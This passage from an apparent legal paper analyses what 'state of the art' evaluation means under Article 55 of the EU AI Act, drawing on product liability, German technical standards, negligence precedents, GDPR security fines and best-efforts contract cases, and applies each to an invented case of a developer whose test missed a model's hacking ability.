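There is a good case for extending the strict measure to testing under the AI Act. The developer decides when to release a model, has the staff to read the research and earns the revenue, while the people harmed by a cyberattack have no say in the release. A standard based on published knowledge rises as soon as an outside researcher finds something, whereas companies could keep a standard based on industry practice low by all testing equally badly. The strict measure is also simpler to apply in one respect, because an official only has to ask whether an accessible method would have revealed the ability, not how much a reasonable developer would have spent looking for it. The wording also supports this reading, since Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged" and the Code places the state of the art beyond best practice.

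But a duty to test differs from a defence to liability. Product liability decides who pays after someone has suffered harm, and a producer may have to pay even if it did nothing wrong. The German bottler, for example, had inspected its bottles seven times. A developer breaches a duty to test by testing badly, even if no one is hurt, and can be fined for it. The AI Act allows that fine only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. To decide whether a developer was negligent, the Commission has to look at what the developer knew and could have known, both of which the European Court of Justice treated as irrelevant to the defence.

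Burton's reasons make the strict measure even harder to transfer to Article 55. He heard about twenty days of evidence on what the blood services could and should have done, then held that the main question did not depend on it. Strict liability exists to spare victims that inquiry, so when he decided whether the blood was defective, he refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infections or how difficult and expensive the precautions would have been. Under Article 55, the only question is how the developer tested. A judge who borrowed the strict measure would be condemning conduct under a rule that courts developed so that they would not have to examine it.

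The burden of proof also differs. A producer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, and loses if the evidence is unclear, whereas a regulator that wants to fine a developer has to prove the infringement.

C-300/95 can carry over in a more limited way, as a sensible account of which research a developer should know about. The developer should know about anything it could realistically have found, from any field, whether or not its competitors had taken it up. This bears directly on whether a recent preprint can belong to the state of the art. Product liability law offers little guidance on how far the developer then had to act on that research.

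Both kinds of law may also apply in the same lawsuit. Under Article 10 of the new Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. Whether Article 55 sets such a requirement is debatable. If it does, a victim would find it easier to prove a defect when the developer had tested too little.

### The January, secret and July methods

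Suppose the model in the invented case is on sale in the EU, and a criminal uses it to break into home computers and destroy thousands of people's family photographs. The owners can claim for lost data, and the criminal's part does not reduce what the developer owes them. Assume the owners have proved that the model was defective and that the defect caused their loss, so only the defence remains.

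Under this reading, the developer's test fell short of the state of the art because it did not use the January method. The preprint describing the method had been public for two months before the test, and outsiders used the method to get the model past the developer's own alarm level. The developer cannot plead that the preprint was a single untested result, because on Tesauro's view one accessible opinion is enough. Nor can it plead that no competitor used the method or that another month of testing would have cost $400,000. Its best argument is that the preprint was hard to find among thousands of others, but this is weak because the preprint was about the ability the developer was testing for.

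If Burton's suggestion is right, the rival's secret method does not count against the developer, so even the strictest reading does not demand the best method in existence. The method could count against the rival if its own model caused harm, since it could hardly describe its own research as inaccessible. A better test raises the standard for other companies only if the company that developed it publishes it. The strict reading therefore gives developers a reason not to share what they learn, which is a problem if safety depends on sharing.

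Whether the July method counts depends on which Directive applies. If the developer released the model in March 2026, the 1985 text governs, and the July research is irrelevant because the court looks only at what was accessible in March. If it released the model in March 2027, the new text governs, and the July research is relevant because the developer still has control of the model through its ability to update it.

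If the January preprint had never appeared, the developer could probably use the defence for an attack in April, when no accessible method would have revealed the ability. For an attack in August it probably could not, unless a court let it choose the day of release as the relevant moment. Article 11 gives a producer no grace period to read a new paper and retest its model. A court that found this too harsh could interpret "accessible" to allow some time, since Tesauro recognised that research takes time to circulate, but a developer could probably expect a few weeks at most for a paper that anyone can download.

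## The view that it means what good practitioners already do

A less demanding reading of "state of the art" holds a developer to the methods that competent people in its field already use. A developer meets this duty if it tests as well as good developers generally do, even if a researcher has published a better method. Engineers and doctors have long worked under similar duties. Courts disagree about whether they can find a field's usual practice inadequate, which matters a great deal in an industry with so few members.

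### Three levels in German law

German safety laws use three phrases for the level of technique they require, and the German Constitutional Court explained how they differ in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of it sued. The Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An appeals court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous plant, but the Constitutional Court upheld the Act and compared its wording with two less demanding alternatives.

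The least demanding phrase is "generally accepted rules of technology". To apply it, a court only has to find out what most practising technicians think. The judges saw that such rules have the disadvantage of lagging behind the technology.

Under "state of the art", a method no longer needs general recognition or practical confirmation. In the German text of the judgment, this moves the legal standard to the front of technical development, similar to the "forefront" in the EU Code. Judges then have to engage with disputes among technicians, which the court acknowledged makes the facts harder to establish.

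The Atomic Energy Act uses the most demanding phrase, "state of science and technology". The authorities must require any precaution that the latest research shows to be necessary. If engineers cannot build it yet, the authorities must refuse the permit.

| Level | What a court has to find out | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | Published standards, testimony about usual practice, a long record of use |
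| State of the art | Which advanced methods work | Comparisons of leading methods, trial results, competing expert opinions |
| State of science and technology | Which precautions current research shows to be necessary | Scientific publications, including work that nobody has yet applied |

German bodies that apply the middle phrase, "state of the art", have interpreted it in ways that bring it back closer to existing practice. The University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, which concerns workplace safety, describes the state of the art as a level successfully tested in practice, and identifies it by comparing solutions that workplaces already use. The federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, looks to existing standards or to models proven in practice. Slides published by LSZ (2025) give an IT security association's definition of it as the best performance available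 on the market. Under any of these definitions, a single company's method could set the level if it works and, under the last, if others can buy it.

The lowest level has also become less distinct. Halstenberg (2025) writes in *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen* that courts applying German building law often treat current written technical rules as generally accepted ones. He thinks legislators should drop the 1871 principle of building by accepted rules because other legal requirements already make builders follow the state of the art.

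Kalkar can only be an analogy for Article 55 of the AI Act, because EU courts interpret EU legislation independently of national law. If Article 55 used the German terms in their German sense, ordinary practice would fall one level short of what it requires.

### Available techniques and acknowledged methods

EU environmental law takes a middle course. Under Directive 2010/75, authorities base the permits of large industrial plants on "best available techniques". "Best" means the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if it has reached a scale at which the industry could use it "under economically and technically viable conditions", taking costs and advantages into account. It must also be reasonably accessible to the operator, but it need not be in use in the operator's own country. Use at a plant abroad can therefore show that a technique is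 available, but a promising laboratory result is usually not enough.

Viability depends on the whole sector, so a company cannot normally plead that its own finances are weak. The American Clean Air Act uses the similar phrase "best available control technology" but has the permitting authority decide what each facility can achieve, taking economic costs into account. European plants also benefit because the Commission publishes conclusions on which techniques qualify, after consulting governments, industry and environmental groups. Nobody publishes an equivalent list for AI testing.

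Medical device law sets a standard closer to ordinary practice. Regulation 2017/745 requires manufacturers to take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art" in making devices safe. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of such devices, explains "state of the art" as what people in technology and medicine currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution.

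The ISO standard gives "state of the art" the same modest meaning without the words "generally acknowledged", so a developer has a reasonable answer to the argument that Article 55 must be stricter because it omits them. But the AI Act uses the phrase both with and without those words, and a court would normally assume that the difference is deliberate.

### When a whole trade lags behind

Custom also matters in negligence law, where the question is whether someone took reasonable care. The leading American opinion on custom, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. The last barge behind each tug sank in a gale off New Jersey. A radio station had forecast strengthening winds the evening before the gale, in time for the tugs to take shelter, but their receivers did not work. The receivers belonged to the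 captains, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them.

Only one line of tugs supplied its crews with radios, but Judge Learned Hand did not accept this as an excuse for the others. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

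Hand believed that a court can find an entire industry's practice inadequate, and lawyers often cite the case for that idea. But he did not need it to decide the case, because the trade had no settled custom about radios. Some owners used them, and he held that those owners were right. Radios were also cheap and fairly reliable. The facts therefore support requiring the practice of a careful minority more directly than they support requiring a method that nobody uses.

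Later American courts have gone further. Go Syfert's list of cases includes a 2002 federal appeal that treated custom as only some evidence of what is reasonable. It also includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which is closer to AI testing. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but Washington's highest court held that it could find doctors negligent for omitting the test despite this custom.

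### The deference English courts give to doctors

English judges have trusted professionals more. In *Bolam* (1957) the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if "a responsible body of medical men" in the same specialty would approve of what he did, even if other doctors disagree. A defendant can therefore rely on the practice of a responsible minority even when the majority is more cautious, whereas in the tugboat case a careful minority raised the standard for everyone.

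*The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) describes how far this went in *Bolitho*. Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in hospital with breathing difficulties, and the doctor responsible for him did not come after two alarming episodes. He then suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage, and later died. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have attended or sent a deputy, but she testified that she would not have put a tube into his airway, the only thing that would have prevented the arrest. Five experts thought any competent doctor would have done it, and three disagreed. The trial judge had some sympathy with the argument that leaving the child without a tube was illogical, but did not think he could substitute his own view for the experts'. The family lost, and the House of Lords upheld the decision in 1997.

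The Lords set a limit, which isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) quotes. A doctor can be liable despite supporting professional opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is reasonable or responsible. The Lords expected this to happen very seldom. Their one medical example was *Hucks v Cole*, in which a doctor had not given a patient penicillin although he knew that her skin infection could lead to blood poisoning. He lost even though several distinguished doctors would have done the same. Lord Justice Sachs thought that if a profession knowingly takes grave risks because of a gap in its practice, a court must examine the gap anxiously, particularly if closing it is easy and cheap.

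*The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that judges routinely choose between conflicting experts, and that the Bolam test hands the decision to the profession whose standards are in dispute. The UK Supreme Court has since narrowed the test. Tan (2024), in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, explains that since 2015 doctors have had to disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would consider significant, whatever other doctors disclose. In 2023 the court kept the Bolam test for deciding which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention, because that depends on clinical judgment. A court could divide AI testing in the same way, deferring to engineers on which method to use but not on whether the public should be told about the method's limits.

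### Is practice a good measure?

The best argument for relying on practice is that a developer can find out in advance what it has to do. A method in regular use is also known to work outside the laboratory at a price companies can pay. An unproven method can waste a team's time, and badly executed fine-tuning can damage a model and lower its score. It also seems unfair to punish a developer in September for ignoring a preprint in March, when nobody could tell which of the many preprints would matter.

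This is fair to developers, but not to people harmed by a cyberattack while the industry is still deciding what good practice is. Practice is also a poor guide in a field that changes quickly. A tug owner who waited a few years to buy a radio ran much the same risk each year, but an AI developer that waits a year to update its tests may be using old ones on a far more capable model.

A more serious problem is that a handful of developers could set a low standard for themselves, even without conspiring, by all testing little. Each saves time and money by testing less, and if the legal standard is common practice, each also becomes safer from liability as its competitors cut back.

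Defenders of this view can answer that courts need not treat common practice as conclusive. Hand's ruling allows a judge to side with the careful minority, and in an industry of five companies, one careful company is a fifth of the field. Even the Lords in *Bolitho* would reject a practice that made no logical sense. This is a good answer, but defenders who give it abandon much of their original position. If a judge can decide whether the usual practice is good enough, practice is only evidence of the standard, and developers lose some of the certainty that made the view attractive.

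### A practice among five to fifteen companies

SB 53's reference to "industry-consensus best practices" suggests a standard based on existing practice, while the Code of Practice calls for signatories to go beyond that practice. Even so, the AI Office has to know what normal practice is before it can decide what exceeds it. A developer that has not signed the Code can more easily argue that Article 55 requires only ordinary practice.

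There may be no established practice to find. Medicine has thousands of doctors who train one another, publish and move between hospitals, so an expert witness can describe what they do without working for the defendant. The Code's drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 providers. If two companies test in the same weak way, it is hard to say whether they are a responsible body of opinion or two companies with the same interest. The number of providers may grow. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

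Secrecy makes this harder. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish only summaries of their model reports, with sensitive commercial information removed if they choose, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The DVGW, the German gas and water association, describes a public objection procedure as a core element of generally accepted rules, and a method that three companies use in private cannot go through such a procedure. Less formal practices, such as giving a model tools in a hacking test, could still spread through published research and outside evaluators who work for several developers. The Code also encourages signatories to share evaluation methods but does not require it.

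The AI Office can request a detailed description of every signatory's evaluations, so it may be the only body able to see what the industry does. But it has to protect commercial secrets. If it measured a developer against a practice that only it could see, the developer could not know the standard in advance. The main reason for using practice as the standard was that developers could know it in advance.

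### The invented case judged by practice

A court using this reading would need to know what most other developers were doing in March, which the facts of the invented case do not include. If those developers routinely fine-tuned models before testing them for hacking ability, the team fell below even the lowest German level, whether or not it had heard of the January preprint. If they used only prompts and simple tools, the team met that level.

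The January method was not yet general practice after two months. It might still be state of the art in the Kalkar sense, which does not require general recognition. The Wuppertal and BSI versions would require evidence that it had worked in practice, and the September retest came too late to provide that. The rival alone used its secret method, much as only one line of tugs supplied radios, but any tug owner could buy a radio, whereas no other developer could obtain the method. For that reason, it was also not available in the sense of the emissions directive. Nobody was known to be using the July method in March.

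In an English court, the developer would look for experts willing to call its test acceptable, and the judge would ask whether their reasons held up. The company's past practice would not be reason enough, because developers know that prompting can miss abilities. A better reason would be that fine-tuning had never added more than ten tasks to the score of a similar model, so a score of 12 seemed safely below the alarm level of 30. If the developer had those results in March, a judge following *Bolitho* would probably accept the explanation, even though the model later solved 36 tasks. Without those results, the case looks more like *Hucks v Cole*. The developer knew of a gap in its testing, the possible harm was grave, and another month's work would have cost $400,000, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue at which SB 53's framework duties begin.

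## How data protection regulators have applied the phrase

Data protection regulators have probably had more practice than anyone else at deciding whether a company's technical measures matched the "state of the art". The phrase appears in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. When hackers steal customer records, a regulator may have to use it to judge the company's defences. These cases are closer to AI testing than the cases about tugboats or infected blood, because they involve computer systems, specialist staff and opponents who keep improving.

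### What Article 32 asks for

Article 32 of the GDPR requires a company that handles personal data to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". When choosing security measures, the company must take into account the state of the art, the costs, the nature and purposes of its work with the data, and how likely and severe any harm to people would be. Britain kept this wording when it left the EU.

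The state of the art is therefore one consideration among several, not a level that everyone must reach. A shop with a short mailing list can reasonably do without a monitoring system that every bank has. Article 55 of the AI Act differs because it requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art and does not mention cost. Security decisions can help show how officials determine the state of the art, but they are less useful for judging how far a developer may fall short of it.

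The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained "state of the art" in its 2020 guidelines on Article 25 of the GDPR, which uses the phrase. The Board calls it a dynamic concept that cannot be fixed at one point in time. Companies have to keep up with the technology available on the market, so a measure that was adequate when they installed it can become inadequate even if it hasn't changed. Recognised standards can help show the current state of the art.

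A guideline by TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, published in English with the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes a way to determine that level. It grades each security measure on how far experts recognise it and how far it has proved itself in practice. A new measure starts as research, with low grades on both. It becomes state of the art at about the time it reaches the market, and later becomes a generally accepted rule once most practitioners know and trust it. The guideline is not binding, but it gives regulators two criteria that experts can assess using evidence.

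### Four British fines

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has published long, reasoned decisions, four of which show what it treats as proof of the expected level.

| Company and year | Main failings | What the ICO measured them against | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2020 | Remote access with only a password; an administrator's password in a plain text file | The airline's own policy, government guidance, industry security guides | £20 million |
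| Interserve, 2022 | Outdated servers; no follow-up to an alert | Well-documented risks, Microsoft's public warnings | £4.4 million |
| Advanced, 2025 | Irregular scans and updates; some remote access with only a password | Published standards, government guidance, tools the company already had | £3.1 million |
| Capita, 2025 | Weak limits on administrator accounts; 58 hours to act on an alert | Its own test reports and targets, published guidance, other providers' response times | £14 million |

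In June 2018 an attacker entered British Airways' network with the password of a cargo contractor's employee in Trinidad and Tobago. The airline's remote access gateway hosted 243 applications, and 13 did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker broke out of the gateway into the wider network, found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file, and in August altered the airline's website so that it copied customers' card details to another site. British Airways only found out in September, from a third party. By then the attacker may have reached the data of about 430,000 people.

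The ICO (2020) began with British Airways' own policy, which required multi-factor authentication for all remote access. The airline said a risk assessment had justified an exception but could not produce a copy. The ICO also cited American and British government guidance and advice from Citrix, the company that made the gateway. It described the missing protections as "readily available and mature solutions", meaning the industry had long known about them. WiredGov's *ICO fines British Airways £20m for data breach* notes that some of the protections came with the Microsoft operating system the airline already used.

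British Airways objected that the ICO was applying an "unduly high standard" with the benefit of hindsight. The ICO agreed that it must not reason purely from hindsight and that a breach of security is not automatically a breach of the law. But it found that the weaknesses were visible beforehand and that any one of several measures would have dealt with the first step of the attack. It also rejected the argument that airlines should not have to meet the same security standards as other industries, because the standard depended on the data a company held rather than on its industry's usual practice.

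The ICO had first proposed a fine of £183 million. According to Clifford Chance's *ICO announces significantly reduced GDPR fine for British Airways* (2020), the regulator reduced this to £30 million after considering the airline's arguments, then took off £6 million for mitigating factors and £4 million for the effects of Covid-19.

The outsourcing company Interserve lost control of data on up to 113,000 current and former employees after a phishing email. It kept personal data on 40 servers running old versions of Microsoft software. ITPro's *UK outsourcer Interserve fined £4.4 million for litany of data protection failings* quotes the ICO's finding that the risks of doing so were "well-known and documented", and Microsoft had publicly warned customers that attackers were targeting such systems. The company also failed to follow up the first alert, according to Burges Salmon's *ICO fines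 Interserve Group Ltd £4.4 million*.

### Tools left unused

In August 2022 attackers stole data on 79,404 people from Advanced, a software supplier to Britain's National Health Service. The data included instructions for entering the homes of 890 of them. The attackers probably took control of the network through Zerologon, a flaw in Microsoft software. Microsoft had released a fix two years earlier. An American government institute had given the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned organisations to install the fix as soon as possible.

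The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Advanced cites sources for the state of the art that a company could have found without reading any research. Under one heading, it cites ISO 27002, an international security standard, and Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that requires companies to install critical updates within 14 days. Under another, it cites advice on multi-factor authentication from Citrix, the NCSC and the ICO itself.

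Advanced also failed to fully apply safeguards it already had. It regularly scanned its corporate network for weaknesses but hardly scanned its health systems. It had a working multi-factor login by spring 2021 but did not extend it to every product, partly because it thought customers would resist. The products with multi-factor login held about 95% of the personal data in the health systems, but the attackers got in through a product without it and could then reach the others.

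The company could not say whether it had fixed the Zerologon vulnerability on the affected server, because it had no accurate record of its updates. The ICO treated this lack of evidence as one reason for finding an infringement. A developer that fine-tunes a model without recording how it did so could face a similar problem.

Although the ICO used headings about the state of the art, its finding on logins was that Advanced had failed to meet "accepted industry standards". That corresponds to the lowest level in the German hierarchy of technical standards. A company that fails to meet the lowest level also fails to meet the higher ones, so the ICO did not need to decide where the state of the art begins.

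### When no standard gives a number

In March 2023 an employee of Capita, which administers pensions and other services for large clients, downloaded a malicious file. Capita's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but its staff took 58 hours to isolate the computer. The attackers took over an administrator's account in just over four hours and eventually stole data on more than 6.6 million people.

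No standard specified how quickly a company must respond to such an alert, so the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Capita compares the company's response with its own target and with other providers' response times. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of these alerts within one hour, but in every month since November 2022 it had done so for fewer than 30%. The ICO also looked up 16 other providers of the same kind of service on a government marketplace. Their published response times ranged from 15 minutes to four hours, with an average of just over one hour. Capita's target was therefore ordinary, and its 58-hour response was far outside the range.

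Capita replied that the target was internal, set deliberately high to improve performance, and that no law or contract required it to respond within an hour. The ICO held that it could consider both a company's internal measures and common practice in the industry. Mondaq's *ICO fines Capita £14 million for data breaches* concludes that a company will struggle to deny that its own policies describe known risks it should have averted.

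Capita's objection has some force, because companies have a reason to set easier targets if regulators turn ambitious ones into legal standards. The comparison with 16 competitors reduces that problem, since a company that set itself a three-day target would still compare poorly with the others. Capita would have missed even the slowest competitor's target by more than two days.

The other main failing was that administrator accounts could move too freely between parts of the network. Security tests in other parts of the business had identified this problem at least three times before the attack, first in August 2022. Capita said its federated structure made it impossible to analyse all the test reports together. The ICO expected Capita to apply what it learned in one part of the business to the others, though not to test every system at once. It accepted that the remedy was complex and potentially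 costly, and weighed that against Capita's size and the danger to the people affected.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took a similar approach in January 2026. It fined the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free a total of €42 million after an attacker reached data from 24 million subscriber contracts. The CNIL criticised a weak login procedure for remote access and poor detection of unusual activity, which are again basic failings.

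### What a breach proves

The European Court of Justice considered in case C-340/21 whether a successful attack is itself proof of poor security. In 2019, hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published data on more than six million people online. One of those people sued the agency for compensation, saying she feared that someone would misuse her data.

The Court ruled in December 2023 that a breach alone does not prove that the measures were inadequate. It read the GDPR as requiring companies and public bodies to manage risk but not to eliminate it. A national court must assess the measures concretely, by identifying the risks that the data handling created and deciding whether the measures, and the way the organisation carried them out, were appropriate to those risks. The organisation has some freedom to choose its measures, but the judge must review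 the substance of that choice, so pointing to a written security policy is not sufficient.

The organisation also bears the burden of proving that its security was appropriate, because the GDPR's principle of accountability requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. The Court added that an expert report is not always necessary or sufficient as proof.

The first part of the ruling applies well to AI testing. If the later discovery of a dangerous ability were enough to prove a test inadequate, an obligation of conduct would become an obligation of result.

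As in product liability, the burden of proof does not carry over to a fine under the AI Act. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the developer has most of the evidence, the Act requires the developer to document its adversarial testing, and missing records counted against both British Airways and Advanced.

### How much the decisions help with AI testing

These decisions show that regulators can apply an open-ended phrase without defining it. The ICO compared what the company did with documents it had written or could easily have read. An AI regulator could do much the same with a developer's safety framework, its results from earlier models, the AI Security Institute's protocol on elicitation and the techniques listed in the Code of Practice. The developer would have fair warning because it can read all of these before it releases a model.

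But nearly all the companies had failed to do things that experts had recommended for years. Citrix had advised multi-factor authentication in 2016, six years before the attack on Advanced. The NCSC had published its advice on administrator accounts five years before the attack on Capita. Decisions like these show that a company cannot ignore old advice, but not how soon it has to adopt a new method, which is often the harder question for a developer testing its most capable model.

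The breaches that reach a regulator tend to involve neglected basics, because attackers usually take the easiest way in. A company whose only failing was not keeping up with last month's research would seldom come to the ICO's attention, so the lack of such cases doesn't prove that recent research falls outside the duty. Judges also haven't tested the ICO's reasoning in the two most recent cases discussed here, because Advanced and Capita both settled and agreed not to appeal.

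Computer security also has institutions that AI testing mostly lacks. When researchers found the Zerologon vulnerability, public bodies scored its severity, issued alerts and told companies how to fix it. Nobody scores new elicitation methods or sets deadlines for adopting them. Until someone does, a regulator will find it much harder to show that a developer should have acted within a few months.

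Capita's slow response to its alert is probably the most useful precedent, because the ICO had to work out the expected level without a published number. The AI Office could similarly compare a developer's testing time, tools and fine-tuning with those of other developers. But it would have fewer companies to compare, and they do not advertise their testing methods on a public marketplace. The comparison would also produce an average of current practice, which the AI Office could use to identify a very poor test but not to show that a signatory has met the Code's higher standard.

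### The invented case before a security regulator

If the AI Office judged the March test the way the ICO judges security, it would probably not fault the developer for missing the January method or the rival's secret one. The January method would still count as research on TeleTrusT's scales, and the rival's method was not on the market.

It would be easier to fault the team for doing no fine-tuning at all, because a company that builds language models almost certainly had the tools and staff to do it. That failure would resemble the one at Advanced, which owned a scanner but did not use it where it was needed. If the developer's other teams had already seen fine-tuning raise the scores of earlier models, the case would also resemble Capita, where one part of the business knew about a weakness and the rest did not act.

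The developer could argue that ordinary fine-tuning might not have revealed the ability, since outsiders reached 36 tasks only with the January method. British Airways similarly argued that its attackers might have found another way in, but the ICO replied that this did not excuse the missing protections. The same reasoning would apply to the developer if the breach is the poor testing itself, although the uncertainty could affect the size of a fine or a victim's claim for compensation.

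Under Article 32 the developer could at least cite the $400,000 cost, but this would not help much, because the ICO expected Capita to bear a complex and expensive project given its size and the risk to other people. The developer would do better with a record from March showing that it had considered fine-tuning and why it had decided against it. If the reasons were good, the September results would not be enough to show that the test was inadequate. Without a record, the developer would be in much the same position as British Airways with its lost risk assessment.

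## The view that it means trying as hard as a committed party would

Many commercial contracts include a promise to use "best efforts" (in England, "best endeavours"), which is an obligation of conduct. If a distributor promises its best efforts to sell a supplier's product and sales collapse, a judge has to decide how hard the distributor tried. A court that took the same approach to AI testing would decide whether the developer had worked as hard as a company that really wanted to find the dangerous ability.

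The contract cases resemble AI testing because in many of them the company that promised to try had a financial reason to fail. A company that buys a drug maker, for example, may agree to pay the former owners another $100 million if regulators approve a drug, and it saves that money if they never do. An AI developer has a similar reason to fail, because if its test reveals a hacking ability, it has to pay for stronger safeguards or postpone the release.

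### A brewer that stopped trying

The leading American case is *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979), which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under New York law. In 1972 Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million plus 50 cents for every barrel it sold over the next six years. It promised to use its best efforts "to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". By its own account it lost $22 million on the brands in the first three years, and by 1975 it was struggling to pay its staff.

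A new owner, Paul Kalmanovitz, took control that spring and rescued the company by cutting costs. He reduced Ballantine's advertising budget from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed a depot that had supplied small shops and bars around New York. Ballantine's sales fell by almost 30% in 1975, while sales for all brewers outside the 15 largest rose by about 2%. Falstaff made a profit of $8.7 million the following year.

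The judges held that Falstaff did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy and could give reasonable consideration to its own interests. But it could not pursue profit without fair regard for Ballantine's sales. Once it was out of danger of insolvency, it had to at least explore ways of slowing the decline in those sales that would not cause substantial losses. It also had to treat Ballantine as well as its own brands. Even that might not be enough, because Falstaff could sacrifice sales of its own beer for profit but had promised someone else to keep Ballantine's sales high.

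The trustee who sued on behalf of the old Ballantine company did not have to identify the steps Falstaff should have taken. Once he showed that Falstaff did not care about Ballantine's sales, Falstaff had to prove that any significant step would have been financially disastrous. A similar approach would help anyone challenging an AI developer, because outsiders seldom know enough about a company's testing to say exactly what it should have tried.

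### The diligence of a reasonable person

In *California Pines Property Owners Ass'n v. Pedotti* (2012), the California Court of Appeal held that when a contract does not define best efforts, the term requires the diligence of a reasonable person in comparable circumstances, which is less than every conceivable effort. Robert Pedotti, a rancher, had to use his best efforts to keep a reservoir full, although he also drew on it to water his fields. Nearby property owners, who wanted a full reservoir for the view, argued that he had to put their interests ahead of his own, as a trustee would, but the court disagreed.

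Pedotti watered his land through open ditches. An enclosed pipe would have been more efficient, but most ranches in the county used ditches, and a sprinkler system for 500 acres would have cost more than $200,000. An expert placed him in "the upper echelon" of ranchers with similar systems, and he won the case.

The same opinion describes an older case, *Gilmore v. Hoffman* (1954), that is more useful for AI testing. A farm's owners had promised their tenant to use their best efforts to supply enough water. When a pump failed, they tried three times to repair it before drilling a new well, and the tenant's crop died in the meantime. The court held that they should have drilled the well when they learned that the pump had stopped. By the same reasoning, a testing team does not use its best efforts if it keeps writing prompts when it has reason to think that only fine-tuning will work.

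### Best, reasonable and commercially reasonable

Lawyers who draft contracts often rank effort clauses on a scale, with "best efforts" at the top and "commercially reasonable efforts" near the bottom. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have given this scale little support. *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017) concerned a failed merger of two pipeline companies. Their agreement required "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain a tax opinion and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the deal, and the state's highest court read both as a duty to take all reasonable steps. A year later, in *Akorn v. Fresenius*, Delaware's Court of Chancery described the scale and found that earlier decisions did not support it.

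*The Unsettled Law of Best Efforts in California* describes a similar default, under which all the phrases mean the same thing unless the contract provides otherwise. Best efforts still differs from good faith, which every party to an American contract owes. Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours* cites a legal treatise that bases good faith on honesty and fairness, and best efforts on diligence, so a company could act honestly and still break a promise of best efforts by not working hard enough.

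English judges have paid more attention to the exact phrase. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), a dispute over the sale of a chemicals business, the judge thought that "reasonable endeavours" probably required a party to try only one reasonable course, whereas "best endeavours" probably required it to try all of them. A testing team bound to use reasonable endeavours could therefore choose one reasonable technique, while a team bound to use best endeavours would have to try every reasonable technique.

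Best endeavours can also require a company to lose money. Blackpool Airport had promised to use its best endeavours to promote Jet2.com's low-cost flights, and for several years it opened early and late to handle them. In 2010, when the airport was making losses, it refused to accept further flights outside its normal hours. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), the Court of Appeal held by two to one that the airport had broken the contract. How far a party can protect its own finances depends on the nature and terms of the agreement. This agreement was to promote low-cost flights, and a low-cost airline needs early departures and late arrivals to make its business work.

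The airport had also argued that the clause was too uncertain to enforce. The majority distinguished a promise with no identifiable content from one that a judge can apply even though its exact limits are hard to define in advance. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commercial Division Update Enforcement of Best Efforts Clauses*, some New York courts refuse to enforce a best efforts clause that contains no objective criteria, while others enforce it anyway. In England, a promise to use best endeavours to find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks would probably be definite enough to enforce, but a promise to use best endeavours to be safe might not be.

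Even a committed party has to pursue only what the contract specifies. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), American sanctions had made it difficult for RTI to pay a shipowner in dollars, as their contract required. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the conversion costs. The shipowner refused, relying on a clause that excused it from performing unless it could overcome the problem by "reasonable endeavours". The UK Supreme Court sided with the shipowner because reasonable endeavours did not oblige it to accept a form of payment the contract did not provide for.

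### Measuring a company against itself

To judge how hard a company tried, a court needs a standard of comparison. Some contracts use the company's own conduct on other projects, which lawyers call an inward-facing standard. An outward-facing standard compares the company's effort with what similar companies would do. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) discusses the difference in its commentary on a recent Delaware case.

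The inward-facing standard led to a very large award in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2026). In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones, eight of which were regulatory approvals. J&J promised to pursue these approvals with the effort it usually gave its own "priority medical device products". Both sides understood that the only J&J product fitting that description was Velys, an orthopaedic robot.

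J&J gave the teams working on Velys aggressive deadlines and cash bonuses for quick approvals, but it made iPlatform, the Auris robot with the most valuable milestones, compete against another J&J robot in seven difficult operations. More than 80 people had to leave their planned work to prepare. iPlatform won, but J&J then combined the two projects despite a year's delay predicted in an internal document. It also replaced the bonuses tied to the milestones in the contract. When the chief executive asked why the combined project was valued lower than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that it looked better after considering the effect on the payments owed to Auris's former owners. J&J abandoned iPlatform in 2021 without submitting it for approval.

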